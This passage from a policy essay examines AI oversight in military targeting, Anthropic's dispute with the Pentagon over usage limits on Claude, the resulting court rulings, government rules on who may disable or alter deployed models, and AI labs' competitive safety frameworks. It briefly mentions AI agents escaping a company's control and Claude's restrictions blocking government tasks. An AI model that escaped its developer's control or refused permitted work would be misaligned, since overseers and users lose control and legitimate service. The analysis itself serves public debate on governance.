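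Independent evidence would have been the most direct safeguard against the reported mistake in Minab, because any clear satellite image from the past ten years should have shown the fence. Central Command has moved in this direction since the strike. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating target information before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, and better alerts will not help if commanders can bypass them as easily as they reportedly did in February.

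Auditors can find mistakes that reviewers missed by thoroughly checking a random sample of targets. If 10 of 1,000 targets are mistaken, a sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 97% chance. If auditors found an outdated record, they would have reason to check others of the same age. They could also plant a few false targets among the real ones to see how many the reviewers catch, as airports do with images of weapons in X-ray scans. They would need a reliable way to remove every false target before anyone could attack it.

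Some audits have to happen after the strikes. Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Cohen's sources say Central Command had not ordered the usual full intelligence review of the Minab strike by early July, and had restricted access to interviews that could help commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry took the review's place. But commanders still ordering strikes needed any practical lessons long before investigators could decide who was at fault.

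A daily limit need not slow a planned attack much. If each target takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers can examine 400 a day. Before the war, they could check the first day's 1,000 targets in two and a half days. They could check 13,000 in about 33 days, which is less than the campaign lasted. The limit would mainly delay strikes on targets that analysts found during the fighting. Commanders could exempt launchers about to fire, if they recorded each exemption and auditors checked whether the danger had been real.

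## When the supplier refuses

The company that makes an AI system can try to rule out a whole kind of use, while reviewers in a command post can only stop individual strikes. A state that feels it cannot do without AI may then try to stop the company from refusing. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest case so far.

### Two limits on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them uses that it forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

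In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform for the Pentagon's whole staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake might do. He objected to mass surveillance because AI makes it possible to learn things about Americans that existing law was not written to address.

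Both limits were only written terms. Nobody disputed in court that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

Two episodes nevertheless worried Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Media reports identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding,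 and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use of Claude.

### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Claude as both essential and too dangerous to keep using.

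Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His formal decision of 3 March was narrower, excluding Anthropic's products from military procurement. The talks continued, and on the morning of 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

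Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the designation rested on two laws. The California case concerns a 2010 law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Washington case concerns a 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. This difference in wording largely explains why the company won one case and lost the other.

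### One win and one loss

The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Iran campaign was under way, and the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, for the time being, Anthropic could keep its contracts with other agencies but could not sign new defence contracts.

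On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's only rationale for its three measures was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of them had been taken. The government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, which officials attributed partly to the company's criticism of them in the press. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing and misused the 2010 law. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another supplier.

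The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The incident that the government repeatedly cited in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected Anthropic of malice or was unhappy with how the company fixed the problem.

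The majority held that motive doesn't matter under the 2018 law. It accepted that Anthropic probably shapes Claude with "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could still worry about what the company might do to the next version. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

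The majority's strongest argument concerns the next version. A deployed model doesn't change, but the Pentagon can't keep using it for years while its opponents get better ones, and only the maker decides how to train the replacement. The 30-day deployment rule increases this dependence because the military must go back to the maker for every release. But the military would depend on any AI company in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Those concerns support testing every company's models thoroughly rather than singling out one company.

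Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

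On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

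#### How urgent the designation was

The 2018 law normally requires the government to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. Hegseth skipped this step by invoking urgency. According to Axios, the government's lawyer said the need for speed also ruled out milder measures, and Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic's response after excluding it. In California, the government failed to show that it could not have heard the company before acting.

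The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and reportedly used it against Iran within a day of Hegseth's announcement. This may be consistent with the announcement, because removing a model from working systems takes time and a sudden gap could be dangerous in a war. But if the department could keep using Claude for six months, it could probably also take a week to hear the supplier's side. The better argument for a designation is that if only the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, the model would have remained in its contractors' products. The D.C. Circuit relied on this argument when it approved a "clean break" instead of an inquiry into each contractor's uses.

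### What is left of a supplier's power to withdraw

The designation punished one supplier for refusing, but two other instruments affect every supplier. The Department of War's January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. It also requires models to be free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

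President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether a company could keep an off switch that works only with official consent, but on either reading the company couldn't use one on its own.

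Suppose a supplier discovers three months after delivery that its model mistakes ambulances for military trucks at dusk. The table shows what the supplier could do under the plain wording of each document, though individual contracts may differ.

| Supplier's response | "Any lawful use" language | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the military | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forbid the use of the model for targeting | Not allowed if the use is lawful | Probably not allowed |
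| Switch off the deployed model | Not addressed | Not allowed without government consent, and perhaps not at all |
| Send a corrected version | Not addressed | Needs government approval |
| Decline to supply the next model | Allowed unless the contract promises it | Not forbidden, but may cost the company its contracts |

The supplier can therefore still warn of a problem, but an official decides whether the model stays in use. That may work well if the official has authority, time and a fallback. In the Minab case, commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings in their own software, and a company's email would be easier to ignore. Neither document specifies who must answer such a warning or how soon. A contract could fill this gap without giving the company a veto. For example, it could require the supplier to report dangerous faults and require a named official, within two days, to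 suspend use or accept the risk in writing.

NSPM-11's demand for approval of each change to a model also has a safety benefit. A company that can change a model on every military computer at once can spread a mistake just as fast, as CrowdStrike did with a faulty update in 2024, and an intruder who breaks into the company may gain the same ability. Requiring approval guards against both, though it also delays urgent repairs. The Pentagon's deployed copies of Claude already met the demand, if the undisputed evidence in the California case is right.

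The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The government can therefore keep using a supplier it has judged unacceptable when losing that supplier would be worse.

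### Who should decide

Commanders can't wait for a company's permission during a fight. Even the Air Force's approval would often have reached the Patriot batteries too late in 2003, and a call to a software company would take longer. Companies are also accountable to their owners and customers, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary. If eight suppliers each wrote their own rules of war, the military would have to plan around eight sets of rules, any of which might change under a new chief executive.

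This argument is much stronger against a veto during an operation than against a limit known in advance. A planner who knows that Claude may not control autonomous weapons can choose another system before the war starts. The arrangement Michael describes, in which the company might grant exceptions by telephone, would have the drawbacks of both, because the planner could not be sure of the answer. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic wanted such a role. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any say over operations beyond its usage limits, and Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

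Anthropic bases its case on what a maker learns while building and testing a model. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Allowing "any lawful use" settles who may decide on a task, but it doesn't show whether the model can do it. For example, a drone that passes legal review may still confuse farmers with soldiers one time in twenty.

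The supplier's knowledge also has gaps. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and it knows less than officers do about the enemy and the other weapons available. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before approving it. The supplier knows most about how likely the system is to fail, and the military knows most about the loss from doing without it, so neither can work out the earlier formula's break-even rate alone. This is a good reason to require the supplier to share its test results, but a weaker reason to give it the final decision.

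The two limits also deserve different treatment. The limit on autonomous warfare rests on a factual claim, that the models are unreliable, so trials could show that it is too strict or outdated. Trials would not answer the objection to mass surveillance, because a model that surveils Americans accurately might be more troubling than one that makes mistakes. The state is right that elected officials should decide whether to permit it. But "any lawful use" leaves that decision to laws that, in Anthropic's view, Congress wrote before such surveillance was possible. Until Congress updates them, a company's refusal is one of the few checks available, though the company is unelected.

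### Eight vendors instead of one

The Pentagon has now cleared eight vendors for its classified networks, up from one. NSPM-11 encourages this by criticising dependence on single vendors and telling agencies to bring in advanced models from several. If suppliers could do the same job and each had an independent 10% chance of withdrawing its model during a war, a force's risk of losing the capability would be 10% with one supplier, 1% with two and 0.01% with four.

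The protection is smaller than that in practice, because several suppliers may withdraw for the same reason. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, so an especially controversial use could provoke objections at several companies at once. The number of vendors on the list also matters less than the number whose models the military has tested on the task. Instructions and software built around one model may work badly with another. If officials start testing a substitute only after the first supplier has left, they will have to use an untested model or go without one.

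If eight suppliers each release a new model every three months, testers will have to evaluate 32 models a year, and the Pentagon's test offices are already short of people.

Having more vendors also gives each one less power to insist on safety terms. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his company's customer. If the Pentagon always buys from whoever asks for the fewest conditions, a careful company loses the business without changing how the military uses AI.

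A military with several good suppliers has less reason to punish one that leaves. If it has already tested a substitute, it can stop using a model that turns out to be unsafe, and it can end a reluctant supplier's contract on ordinary commercial terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Having more suppliers also makes it harder for the Pentagon to argue that one company's refusal endangers the country.

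### Whether companies are free to wait

The discussion so far has assumed that an AI company, unlike a ship's crew, can refuse without disaster. Refusing can still be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the measures. A smaller company might have given in to the same pressure.

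Competitors create a different kind of pressure. The largest AI companies have allowed for it in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability requires.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

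The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser and does not list conditions like OpenAI's. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version went further and dropped the company's general promise to stop on its own when safeguards were not ready. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do, and it provides for a delay mainly when Anthropic is in the lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

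All three companies have therefore written a version of the argument from necessity into their own rules, but their reasoning differs from a military's. Declining is more harmful for a military when its enemy has a better weapon. When a company's rival has an unsafe model, declining is less useful because people who want to misuse AI will go to the rival. If a model without safeguards would lead to ten serious attacks a year, and a rival already offers one just like it, a second might add only one more attack, so safeguards on the second would prevent one attack instead of ten.

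That reasoning applies to misuse but not to accidents. If a company's own AI agents may escape its control, a rival's reckless release doesn't reduce that danger, and a second reckless release adds to it. The same is true of Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, because a rival's looser contract with the Pentagon doesn't make Claude any better at telling soldiers from civilians.

OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival should prevent two companies with the same rule from taking turns undercutting each other. But it still lets the least careful company set the baseline that the others must exceed. A company may also have poor evidence that a rival lacks safeguards, since it can see what the rival has released but not all the protections behind it.

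#### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic then waited, without requiring its rivals to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. The company is continuing smaller-scale research.

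Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible when one company pauses part of its work and the others do not fully follow, as in Gan's model of competing labs.

The estimate covers only one possible benefit of the delay, its effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive anywhere. Six weeks of security work could also make Anthropic's next model harder to steal or manipulate, even if rivals don't slow down. Nobody outside the company can yet say how much safer the model will be. A fair test would compare its security and behaviour before and after the extra work. The delay does show that a leading developer can choose to stop for six weeks while competing with others.
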